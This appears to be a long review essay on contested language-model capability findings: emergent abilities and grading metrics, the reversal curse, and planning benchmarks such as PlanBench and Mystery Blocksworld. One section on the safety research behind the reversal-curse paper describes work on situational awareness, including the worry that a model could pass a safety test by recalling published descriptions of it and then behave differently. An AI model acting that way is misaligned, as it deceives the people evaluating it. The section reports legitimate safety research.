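Wei and colleagues had considered the metric's role before their critics did, warning that exact string match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They also found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among models whose scores were near chance. But they thought this only partly explained the jumps. On three tasks that required written answers, the jump remained under every metric BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that two of these, BLEU and ROUGE, can also change abruptly. In their simulations, a slight increase in the error rate per token made both scores drop steeply.

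Other results in Wei and colleagues' appendix are harder to dismiss. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve also bent at the model size where scores began to rise sharply. On three multiple-choice tasks, LaMDA's average log-probabilities for right and wrong answers rose together as the models grew, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at the size where accuracy rose. Below that size, larger models were apparently less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

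The Brier score complicates the rescoring of LaMDA because it can improve just because a model becomes less overconfident. It adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score halves even though neither model picks the right answer more often than chance. A Brier curve can therefore be smooth even when the ability itself appears at a threshold.

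In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues looked for thresholds by plotting test scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them twelve tests. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent, and a set of school math problems in each language, models scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and improved after that.

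Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics for MMLU and its Chinese equivalent. The probability models assigned to the right answer began to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score started improving earlier, but they note that this does not always mean a model is getting better at the task.

This is good evidence that grading doesn't explain every threshold, but it supports a weaker claim than sudden emergence, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold. The evidence also comes mainly from three large training runs, since the 28 smaller models never scored better than guessing on these four tests. And because the threshold is a level of loss, a smaller model can cross it with enough training. According to Du and colleagues, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it had more training text and better filtering.

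*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that learned to recall and continue sequences. Most of them improved abruptly at about the same loss regardless of size, though the smallest model was an exception on one measure.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities may appear abruptly. They discuss a hypothesis from Eric Michaud and colleagues that language modelling consists of many separate skills, and that larger networks have room for more of them. A network could then do a task that requires several skills only once it had learned them all. Schaeffer and colleagues call the hypothesis very interesting and say it needs more study.

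### Predicting scores

The original claim was that the jumps were sudden and that nobody could foresee them. The 2023 paper argued that better metrics would show "smooth, continuous, predictable" improvement. But Schaeffer's later work showed why even smooth improvement can be hard to predict.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely models' performance correlated with the computing power used to train them. When they measured performance by the log-probability a model gave the right answer, out of everything it might have written, about 90% of the items in one set of science questions had a correlation above 0.75. That share fell to 40% when they considered only how the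 model divided its probability among the options offered, and it fell further when they graded answers as simply right or wrong.

Scores are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. The right answer has become more probable, but the model now chooses the wrong one. A forecaster would have to predict how the probability of every option changes. The Brier score is continuous but also depends on the wrong options, and switching to it did not restore the lost correlation. A continuous metric is therefore not enough to make scores predictable, though a reader of the 2023 paper might have expected it to be. The largest models in the study had only about 13 billion parameters, so its results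 are little direct evidence about the "frontier" systems in its title.

Later papers also describe the problem as unsolved. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) holds that extrapolating task scores remains a challenge even with carefully constructed metrics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments, but that these trends frequently break down across models that were built and trained differently. Average scores across many benchmarks may be easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite work by Samir Gadre and others, who found clearer trends when they combined dozens of benchmarks. However, a developer could not tell from such an average that one particular ability was about to appear.

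### What the paper claimed and what people repeated

The 2023 paper won one of two awards for outstanding main-track papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference (Globerson, Saenko and colleagues, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, 2023). The broad version of its conclusion had begun to circulate months earlier. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, dropped the question mark from the paper's title and added that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". The experiments had compared ways of grading answers, so they could not support such a general claim.

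The paper's own wording was partly responsible. In Schaeffer and colleagues' preprint, a figure caption ends by saying that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". The conference version ends the caption more cautiously, saying that the metric can explain why emergence is observed without a fundamental change in the models, but it still opens with the stronger claim. The limitations section is the clearest. It says that nothing in the paper should be read as a claim that large language models cannot display emergent abilities, only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities" appear to be mirages.

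In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that such arguments were worth discussing but did not convincingly debunk emergence. By 2026 both readings were in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats emergent abilities as real but their suddenness as contested. ReFORM Reading Group's Stanford slides on the 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), include the question "Is this real?" and give the paper's answer as "no".

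## The reversal curse

A language model that learns "A is B" in training often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described and named this failure. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may learn to say who Tereshkova was, yet be unable to name the first woman in space. Grading, the main issue in the dispute over emergence, cannot explain this result, because the researchers measured the probability of the right answer as well as whether the model gave it.

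### Invented celebrities

Outsiders rarely know exactly what text a company's model was trained on, so the researchers used facts about invented people. They used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions, then paired them at random. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, meaning they trained the existing model further on a small amount of new text.

Thirty of the facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Another thirty put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". A third group of thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be turned round. With 30 wordings of each fact in each order, the training set came to 3,600 short documents. The test used ten new wordings per fact. The largest GPT-3 scored as follows:

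| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because the answer had to match exactly, which is harder with a description than with a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned something. If training had raised the probability of the right name from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 300, the model would still almost never have given it. The researchers therefore took the facts that put the name first, prompted the models with the descriptions, and compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, each trained three times. None of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, and in eleven of them the correct name was on average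 slightly less probable than the random one. In one run of the largest model, the averages work out to about 1 in 35,000 for the correct name and 1 in 29,000 for the random one. With only 30 facts, the comparison could miss a small effect, but the results give no sign that training made the correct name more likely than a random one.

The researchers tried to make reversal work by varying the training settings, testing another family of models (Meta's Llama-1), enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents, and replacing the descriptions with questions and answers. In the question-and-answer version, the training text instructed Llama-1 models how to answer particular questions. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction put the question before the answer, and below 7% when it put the answer first. The researchers concede that a negative result is hard to prove, because a setting they had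 not tried might work.

### GPT-4 and the parents of celebrities

The second experiment used real people and no extra training. The researchers asked GPT-4 for the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, a film database. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. For each pair, they then asked it ten times to name the parent's child, and counted a success if any answer was the celebrity. GPT-4 succeeded for only 33% of the pairs. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but failed to name him as her son.

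The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the team found 519 facts that GPT-4 could reproduce in only one direction. But 519 is 33% of 1,573, so it is probably the number of facts GPT-4 did reverse. The model failed on about twice as many.

The 79% covers all the celebrities, but the 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Choosing pairs this way favours the celebrity-to-parent direction, because it leaves out any pair that GPT-4 could recall only from the parent's name.

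GPT-4 may also have known some answers it did not give. OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and the prompt gave it the option of answering "I don't know". Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so withheld answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4 could sometimes name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son with a different prompt, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues noted in *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a forum post that introduced the paper.

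A more basic doubt is that the celebrity test may only measure how rarely people write the reverse sentence. As the researchers suspected, many more texts introduce Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother than introduce Tom Cruise as her son. This imbalance fits the reversal curse, which would explain why a model that has read one order cannot supply the other. But the test cannot distinguish the curse from the ordinary difficulty of recalling rare facts, and the researchers call its conclusions "somewhat tentative". The tests with invented celebrities provide better evidence because the researchers controlled how often each order appeared.

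The reverse question may be harder for people too. Tom Cruise's name identifies one famous man, but few people would recognise his mother's name unless they were already thinking of him. In the forum thread *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, one participant suggested asking each question to a separate group of people. Berglund and colleagues assert that a person who learns such a fact can also answer the reverse question, but they did not test this. They cite studies in which people find it harder to recall sequences backwards than forwards, though they know of no human effect as stark as the one in their first experiment.

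The same thread recommends testing chatbots on minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'. Like the adversarial test sets that Bowman criticised, a list of cases chosen for being hard can show that the failure exists, but not how common it is.

### Why the order matters

GPT-3 and most other language models are autoregressive, so they learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. If A comes before B in a sentence, training on the sentence raises p(A) and p(B | A), the probability of B once the model has read A. The reverse question gives B and asks for A, so it depends on p(A | B). *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the forward sentence does not directly train this prediction.

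Berglund and colleagues sketched a similar mechanism. Learning "A is B" may change the network's internal representation of A so that it contains information about B. It would make sense to add information about A to the representation of B as well, but each training update is based only on predicting B from A.

Probability theory allows a model to expect the text "A is B" without expecting "B is A", since the two are different strings of words. The researchers argue that because people often write the same fact both ways, a good learner would notice the pattern and make the second string more probable after training on the first. They found no sign that GPT-3 did this, even when the training set included other facts in both orders.

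Roger Grosse and colleagues found independent evidence of the reversal curse in models of up to 52 billion parameters by estimating how much individual training examples had influenced a given output. Examples in which A came before B had far more influence on a model's tendency to complete A with B than examples in which B came first.

### What the same models could do

The reversal curse affects facts a model has stored in its weights. When Berglund and colleagues put a fact in the prompt, with three worked examples, and asked for it in reverse, GPT-3 was right 100% of the time at almost every size. Even the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, got at least 96.67%. A model that could not infer "B is A" from "A is B" would have failed this test too.

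Weaker models do sometimes fail this easier test. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 often assigns a higher probability to the wrong name than to the correct one in statements about fathers and sons, even when the prompt states the relationship. GPT-2 still made this error after its full training on web text.

In the abstract of the first version of *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues wrote that models "exhibit a basic failure of logical deduction", a phrase that The Decoder repeated. For the version that appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024, they removed the phrase from the abstract and added that models can deduce the reverse of a fact given in the prompt. The first version had said this only in the body. The revised introduction still offers "a basic failure of logical deduction" in training as one way to see the result.

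### The safety research behind the paper

The contrast between facts in the prompt and facts from training came from work on AI safety. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues studied situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge that it is a model and its ability to recognise whether people are testing it or using it. They feared that a model could pass a safety test by recalling published descriptions of it, then behave differently.

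To study a simple form of this ability, they trained models on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and then asked for Pangolin's reply to an ordinary question, without mentioning German in the prompt. The models failed after standard fine-tuning but succeeded when the training text included many paraphrases of each statement. Larger models did better.

According to the list of contributions in *The Reversal Curse*, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland discovered the curse while working on another project, in which all the authors had taken part. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, paid for part of the work. In September 2023 the group published both *The Reversal Curse*, which reports a limit on what models infer from training data, and a paper from the other project warning about what they might infer.

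### Training on both directions

The paper's abstract says that data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training text) does not alleviate the curse. But the paraphrases added for each test fact always kept its original order, so they did not train the model to complete the fact in the reverse order.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards. They reversed the word order but could keep names intact, so that "Daphne Barrington directed A Journey Through Time" would become "A Journey Through Time directed Daphne Barrington". The method doubles the number of training tokens. Their models did better on standard tasks than a standard model trained on the same text, which therefore had half as much training. They also did far better on reversal when both used the same computing power.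 The team argues that more ordinary text would not solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely in a collection of any size.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure independently and published it a few days after Berglund and colleagues. They trained models from scratch on synthetic data, which answers the objection that fine-tuning is too brief or too artificial to represent how models normally learn. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), they conclude that language models "simply cannot perform inverse knowledge search", whatever the size of the model or its training set, and add that GPT-4 and Llama-3 still failed such questions in May 2024. Their experiments support this conclusion for models that learn facts in one order, but later results from Golovneva and colleagues show that it does not hold for every training method.

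Theorists then examined why models don't learn the reverse link during training. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2024) analysed how the weights of simplified models change as they train. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) analyses another simplified model, in which one block of weights stores the forward links and another stores the reverse links. It proves that training on forward facts alone fills the first block and leaves the second at zero. The model then gives the right answer to a reverse question the same score as every wrong one. GPT-3 came close to this in the comparison with random names.

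### Learning from the prompt and learning from training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the test of invented celebrities with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared the probabilities it gave to the correct name and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. With the entire training set in its prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning on the same text, it scored close to zero because it always assigned higher probabilities to names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question.

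The researchers then had a model restate the training facts and draw inferences from them, including reversals, and added the results to the training text. Fine-tuning on this larger set raised the score almost to the level the model reached when the facts were in the prompt. A model's ability to reverse facts in its prompt can therefore make up for its failure to reverse facts it has learned, though this takes extra computing during training.

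They also found an exception to the curse when they trained a model on facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, using nonsense words in place of the real ones so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. A model that learns "birds include eagles" may also learn that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that "eagles are a type of bird". The facts about invented celebrities had no such connections. A score of zero on isolated facts may therefore underestimate how well models can reverse knowledge that is connected to other things they have learned.

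### Models that fill in gaps

If left-to-right prediction causes the curse, models that learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence should suffer less from it. Ang Lv and colleagues reported early evidence of this in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023). GLM, a model trained partly by filling in gaps, answered about 80% of reverse questions, while Llama answered none. The two models differ in other ways, so fine-tuning Llama itself is a better test. Its score rose by about 70 percentage points when the team fine-tuned it to use words on both sides of a gap.

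Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the mechanism more directly. They trained one set of models to fill in gaps. They trained another to predict from left to right, but placed a copy of each fact with some words missing before the complete version, so that the model could see B when predicting A. On invented celebrities, the first method scored 86.4% and the second 45.0%, while ordinary training scored close to zero. When they repeated the training without ever hiding A, the name that the reverse question asks for, both methods fell to 0%, as they did on two other sets of facts. The models had to practise predicting A from B, because seeing words on both sides was not enough.

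Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a single internal representation of each fact that served both directions, but found little sign of one. A fact and its reverse were far apart inside the network, and a simple classifier could not reliably distinguish these pairs from certain pairs of different facts. The models seem to have stored a second entry for the reverse direction, though the classifier could have missed a more complex connection.

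Diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in hidden words in any order, also reduce the problem without removing it. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), recent studies still find reversal failures in them. The paper also says that, as a result, editing a stored fact may change a model's answer to the forward question but not to the reverse question.

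### The newest models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how much the order of a fact matters in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and called a question "direct" if its answer came second in the original text and "reverse" if its answer came first. They counted only facts that a model could reproduce when given the preceding part of the article. With extended reasoning off, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. All but one model did worse on reverse questions. When GPT-5 could reason first, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

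These figures show that the gap in ordinary use is now much smaller than GPT-4's results on celebrities suggest. But GPT-5 has probably read many Wikipedia facts in both orders, so the figures do not show what it would do with a fact it had read in only one.

When given a choice of answers, the models did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but fail to recall it. A simpler possibility is that a model can start from the right name when it is among the options and use the forward link to check it. Reasoning may help similarly, by letting a model propose names and test each one. Lampinen and colleagues did not show their model the options, and it failed.

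### A failure of recall or of logic

In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text included the fact that A was the father of B but never that B was the son of A. Answering "Who is the son of A?" requires using "son" as the inverse of "father", but follows the order of the training text, from A to B. Answering "Who is the father of B?" requires a fact that was in the text, but in the opposite order.

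In the best runs, the models correctly answered over 95% of the questions that required the inference, but only about 50% of those that asked for the stated fact in reverse. For facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, accuracy was almost the same in both directions. The models were small and the sentences came from templates, so the percentages may not carry over to large commercial models. Still, it is hard to explain by a lack of logic why models that had learned how the two relations fit together had trouble getting from B back to A.

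Several groups, using different models and data, have reproduced the narrow finding that left-to-right training on a fact in one order does not teach a model to retrieve it in the other. The mechanism offered for this also predicted which remedies would work. Paraphrases in the same order did not help, reversed text did, and training the model to fill in gaps helped only when the gaps included the missing name. The main correction is that connected knowledge can sometimes make up for a missing direction.

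The wider claim that models lack basic logic was doubtful from the start, since GPT-3 could reverse facts in its prompt, but papers still repeat it. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) uses GPT-4's 79% and 33% to argue for architectural limits, and says that equal exposure to both orders would not solve the problem. This is true if the model sees only other facts in both orders, which did not help GPT-3, but false if it sees each fact in both orders, as the results on jobs show. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still lists GPT-4's answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son among failures of logic.

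## Planning tests from GPT-3 to reasoning models

Researchers who test planning worry that a model may retrieve a solution it could not have worked out, which is the opposite of the reversal curse, where a model has stored a fact but cannot retrieve it. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In classical planning, the simplest kind, there is one agent, every action has a predictable effect, and the planner knows the whole situation from the start.

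The standard example is Blocks World, which Apple's researchers later used as one of their four puzzles. Suppose a blue block sits on an orange block, and a red and a yellow block sit beside them on the table. The goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. A single hand moves one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. The shortest plan has four moves: lift the blue block off the orange one, put it on the table, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the blue one.

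A planning program represents the situation as a set of facts, such as "the blue block is on the orange block". Each action has preconditions, which must be among the facts before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Lifting the blue block off the orange block requires that blue is on orange, that blue is clear (has nothing on top of it), and that the hand is empty. The action deletes those three facts and adds that the hand holds blue and that orange is clear. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal is among the facts at the end. Software can check this without human judgment.

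### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned such problems into a set of tests for language models, later named PlanBench. The paper came from Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University. The group's software generates random problems, writes them in English, translates the model's answer back into formal actions, and checks the result. In the main test, any valid plan counts, however long. In other tests, the model must find an optimal plan, predict the outcome of a series of actions, or repair a plan after something unexpected happens.

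A model that solves a Blocks World problem may be relying on what it has read about blocks. The final version of PlanBench therefore includes problems with the same structure but different names. In Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words replace the names of the objects, facts and actions. The four-move plan above looks like this:

| Blocks World | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Feast object b from object c |
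| Put down blue | Succumb object b |
| Pick up orange | Attack object c |
| Stack orange on blue | Overcome object c from object b |

The prompt gives all the rules in the new vocabulary. To perform "feast", for example, object b must "crave" object c. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. A conventional planning program ignores what names mean, so it treats the ordinary and renamed problems identically.

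People would probably also find it harder to plan with "feast" and "succumb" than with blocks. In 2022 the group said only "anecdotally" that people find even the ordinary problems easy, and said it planned a proper study. A low score on renamed problems is good evidence that a model depends on familiar names, but weaker evidence that it cannot plan at all.

### Scores from 2022 to 2024

The group tested the original GPT-3 in 2022 and added newer models in the final version of the PlanBench paper, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) then tested ten ordinary language models and two versions of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They call this new type a "large reasoning model", or LRM. The table gives the main results.

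| Model | Reported in | Blocks World | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2022 | 3 of 500 (0.6%) | |
| InstructGPT-3 | 2023 | 41 of 600 (6.8%) | |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 206 of 600 (34.3%) | 26 of 600 (4.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | September 2024 | 376 of 600 (62.6%) | 5 of 600 (0.8%) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 587 of 600 (97.8%) | 317 of 600 (52.8%) |

The prompts for the first three models included one solved problem before each new one, while the Llama and o1-preview scores given here come from prompts with no solved example. The 600 problems involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 moves to solve.

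GPT-3 sometimes failed even when it didn't have to plan. In one test, the new problem differed from a solved example only in the order of the parts of the goal, so the model just had to repeat the example's plan. It did so 77.4% of the time.

The 2024 paper's abstract describes progress before o1 as "surprisingly slow". That fits the renamed problems, on which no ordinary model reached 5%, but it is a strange description of a rise from 0.6% to 62.6% in a little over two years. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on the renamed problems because it refused to answer. Google's safety filter apparently flagged the talk of attacking and succumbing as potentially dangerous. This is clearly a test artefact, and the group left the score blank instead of recording a zero.

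The paper also made some effort to bring out the models' abilities. It used prompts with and without an example, and gave the problems in English because ordinary models did better with English than with formal notation. But the English prompt without an example told the model to give only the actions in the plan. An ordinary model that followed this instruction couldn't write out its reasoning first, whereas o1-preview produces hidden reasoning before it answers.

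Another experiment makes it harder to blame the prompt. The group gave GPT-4 a key that translated every term in Mystery Blocksworld back into blocks, and invited it to use the key while solving the problems. GPT-4 solved only 10% of them, although it could already translate well and solve about a third of the ordinary problems. A model able to combine the two skills should have come close to its ordinary score.

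### Where o1-preview failed

The group replaced Mystery Blocksworld's misleading words with newly generated random strings, in case o1-preview had seen the original problems in training. The model's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%. Earlier models had scored zero on such problems. Contamination could explain the drop, but the prompt's format also changed, and copying a string like "j4gv801gnu2it0yj" correctly many times may be difficult in itself.

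The largest drop came with longer problems. On 110 Blocks World problems with ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks, and shortest plans of 20 to 40 moves, o1-preview scored 23.63%. Some decline was inevitable because one wrong move fails the whole plan, but that explains little of this drop. If a typical plan in the original set has eight moves and errors are independent, o1-preview's score of 97.8% there means it got about 99.7% of its moves right. At that rate, it would complete a 30-move plan about 92% of the time. Its actual score implies that it got only about 95% of moves right, so its error rate per move was much higher on the longer problems.

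In one of the failures, o1-preview had to rebuild a tower of six blocks in a different order. Putting all the blocks on the table and then building the new tower from the bottom solves every problem of this kind, and here it takes 20 moves. On its fourth move, o1-preview put block b on block c while another block was still on c. The model seems to have lost track of where the blocks were, since the problem requires no clever search.

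The comparison between short and long problems is imperfect because the paper's example of a longer problem is in formal notation, while the original 600 were in English. The researchers also noticed that the amount of reasoning o1-preview did levelled off on hard problems. They suspected that OpenAI had limited it and acknowledged that this might have lowered the scores. The result is solid evidence that o1-preview was unreliable on longer problems in September 2024, a week after its release, but it could not establish a lasting limit on reasoning models.

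The group also tested 100 problems with impossible goals, such as having block c on block d and block d on block c. The model correctly called 27% of them impossible, returned a full plan for 54%, and mostly left the rest blank without explanation. Earlier models had almost never recognised an impossible problem, so 27% was an improvement. But with random strings, the model also called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

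A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added 200 problems about moving packages by truck and plane. o1-preview solved 94% with ordinary names and 52% with random strings in their place. In the September study, 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 Blocks World problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

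### Harder problems and newer models

*The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with LAMA, a planning program, on much harder problems. The researchers used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including elevators, delivery vehicles, planetary rovers and Blocks World with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new problems, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a checker verified every plan. LAMA had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. A 2026 revision added newer models and compared them with more than one planner.

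| Solver | Ordinary names, of 360 | Random strings, of 360 | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Best planner in the 2026 revision | 234 | 234 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026 revision) | 245 | 231 | 94% |

The tie between GPT-5 and LAMA depends heavily on the mix of problems. GPT-5 did far better in two domains, one about serving sandwiches to children with allergies and one about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. In the other six domains combined, LAMA solved 171 problems and GPT-5 solved 122. In Blocks World, LAMA solved 28 and GPT-5 solved 21.

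Even so, the models had improved greatly since o1-preview. They produced several valid plans of more than 500 moves. GPT-5 still solved about a quarter fewer problems when the names were random, so familiar words continued to help it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost as many as before, although it generated much more reasoning on the renamed problems. In Blocks World, it solved 28 renamed problems and 21 of the originals. With 45 problems per domain and one attempt at each, some of that difference may be luck.

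### Kambhampati's position

Kambhampati attributes the early failures to ordinary language models working by approximate retrieval. In his account, they assemble an answer from patterns in their training text, so it tends to resemble a plan whether or not its steps fit together. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), he holds that models can neither plan nor check their own plans independently, and that they resemble advanced versions of older programs that predict a word from the few words before it.

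He and his colleagues also give practical advice in a 2024 position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. In an LLM-Modulo system, a model proposes a plan and a separate program checks it. The program reports any errors to the model, which tries again. The system releases only plans that pass. *Hierarchical Planning for Complex Tasks with Knowledge Graph-RAG and Symbolic Verification* (2025) notes that feedback from a checker significantly improved models' results in the group's experiments. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, this approach reached 82% on a subset of the Blocks World problems before o1 existed.

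The checker guarantees that the system will not release an invalid plan, provided the formal description of the problem is right. The model may still never propose a valid plan. Conventional planners can also fail to find one, as LAMA did on 156 of the 360 competition problems, but any plan they return is correct.

Other researchers have tried to do without the checker. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) objects to the development work and computing that external tools require, and argues that better prompting can dramatically improve a model's own planning. Others have given more of the work to conventional software. In *SokoBench* (2026), reasoning models translated Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, into formal notation for a planning program to solve. This was considerably slower than letting the models reason alone.

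The results on renamed problems are the best evidence against Kambhampati's explanation. If models only retrieve patterns tied to familiar words, they should fail when those words disappear, even if they improve on ordinary problems. Non-reasoning models behaved as he predicted. Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 problems with ordinary names and 5 with misleading ones, so almost none of its progress carried over. Reasoning models did not follow this pattern. With random strings as names, o1-preview solved 38% as many problems as it did with ordinary names and GPT-5 solved 74% as many. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94% as many, on problems that were almost certainly new to it.

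A newer model may sometimes work out that the random strings describe Blocks World and then retrieve what it knows about blocks, but retrieval alone would not explain its success. The model would also have to recognise the structure without any names, translate the problem, solve it, and translate the answer back. The group argued that GPT-4 would have benefited from the translation key if it could combine steps of reasoning, so by the group's own standard, a model that succeeds without the key is doing more than retrieval.

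The group largely accepts this for reasoning models. It calls o1 an "approximate reasoner", unlike the "approximate retrievers" before it, and attributes the change to additional training and to the reasoning o1 does before answering. The distinction rests on more than scores, since OpenAI presented o1 as a new kind of model and o1 visibly spends more computation on some problems than on others. One could still object that moving any model that succeeds into a different category makes the original claim impossible to refute. This objection has some force because OpenAI had published few details and the group admits it was speculating about how o1 works. The remaining claim covers only language models that answer without extended reasoning, which is much narrower than a claim about language models in general.

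Kambhampati's advice to use a checker does not depend on this explanation. A system that is right 94% of the time still needs a checker if a wrong plan could injure someone, and Corrêa and colleagues needed one to identify the models' valid plans. Since even an accurate planner can need a checker, high scores cannot refute the advice, and the fact that the advice is sound is not evidence that models can't plan. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) still calls the planning capabilities of language models "contested".

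### Repeated testing by the original group

Kambhampati's group, unlike the researchers Bowman criticised, kept repeating a test that models had failed. From 2022 it ran new models on a fixed set of Blocks World problems, and it published o1-preview's score of 97.8% within about a week of the model's release. People who had cited the group's work as evidence that language models cannot stack five blocks could therefore find the newer result, from a model that succeeded, in the same group's work.

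Because the test stayed nearly the same, readers can also see what kind of progress took place. Results on the renamed problems showed that Llama's 62.6% on ordinary problems was not the large step towards planning it would otherwise have seemed. When o1-preview then solved half of the renamed problems, the change was easy to recognise, and the group called it a "quantum improvement".

The group generated fresh strings because repeated testing on a public set of problems increases the risk of contamination. After o1-preview scored 97.8% on the original set, the group also moved on to longer and impossible problems, since the original set could reveal little more about that model. Critics might say that the group changed the test as soon as a model did well on it, but it published the old score alongside the new ones.

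### Whether the titles kept up

The group's paper titles changed less steadily than the scores it reported. In 2022 it called its first paper *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, although it had tested only GPT-3 and wrote in the text that it was not suggesting that no language model could ever do such reasoning. By 2023, when GPT-4 scored 34.3%, the group had renamed the paper *PlanBench: An Extensible Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models on Planning and Reasoning about Change*, a title that states no result. It used "can't plan" again in the title of the position paper and in a September 2024 title, when the best ordinary model could solve 62.6% of the original problems.

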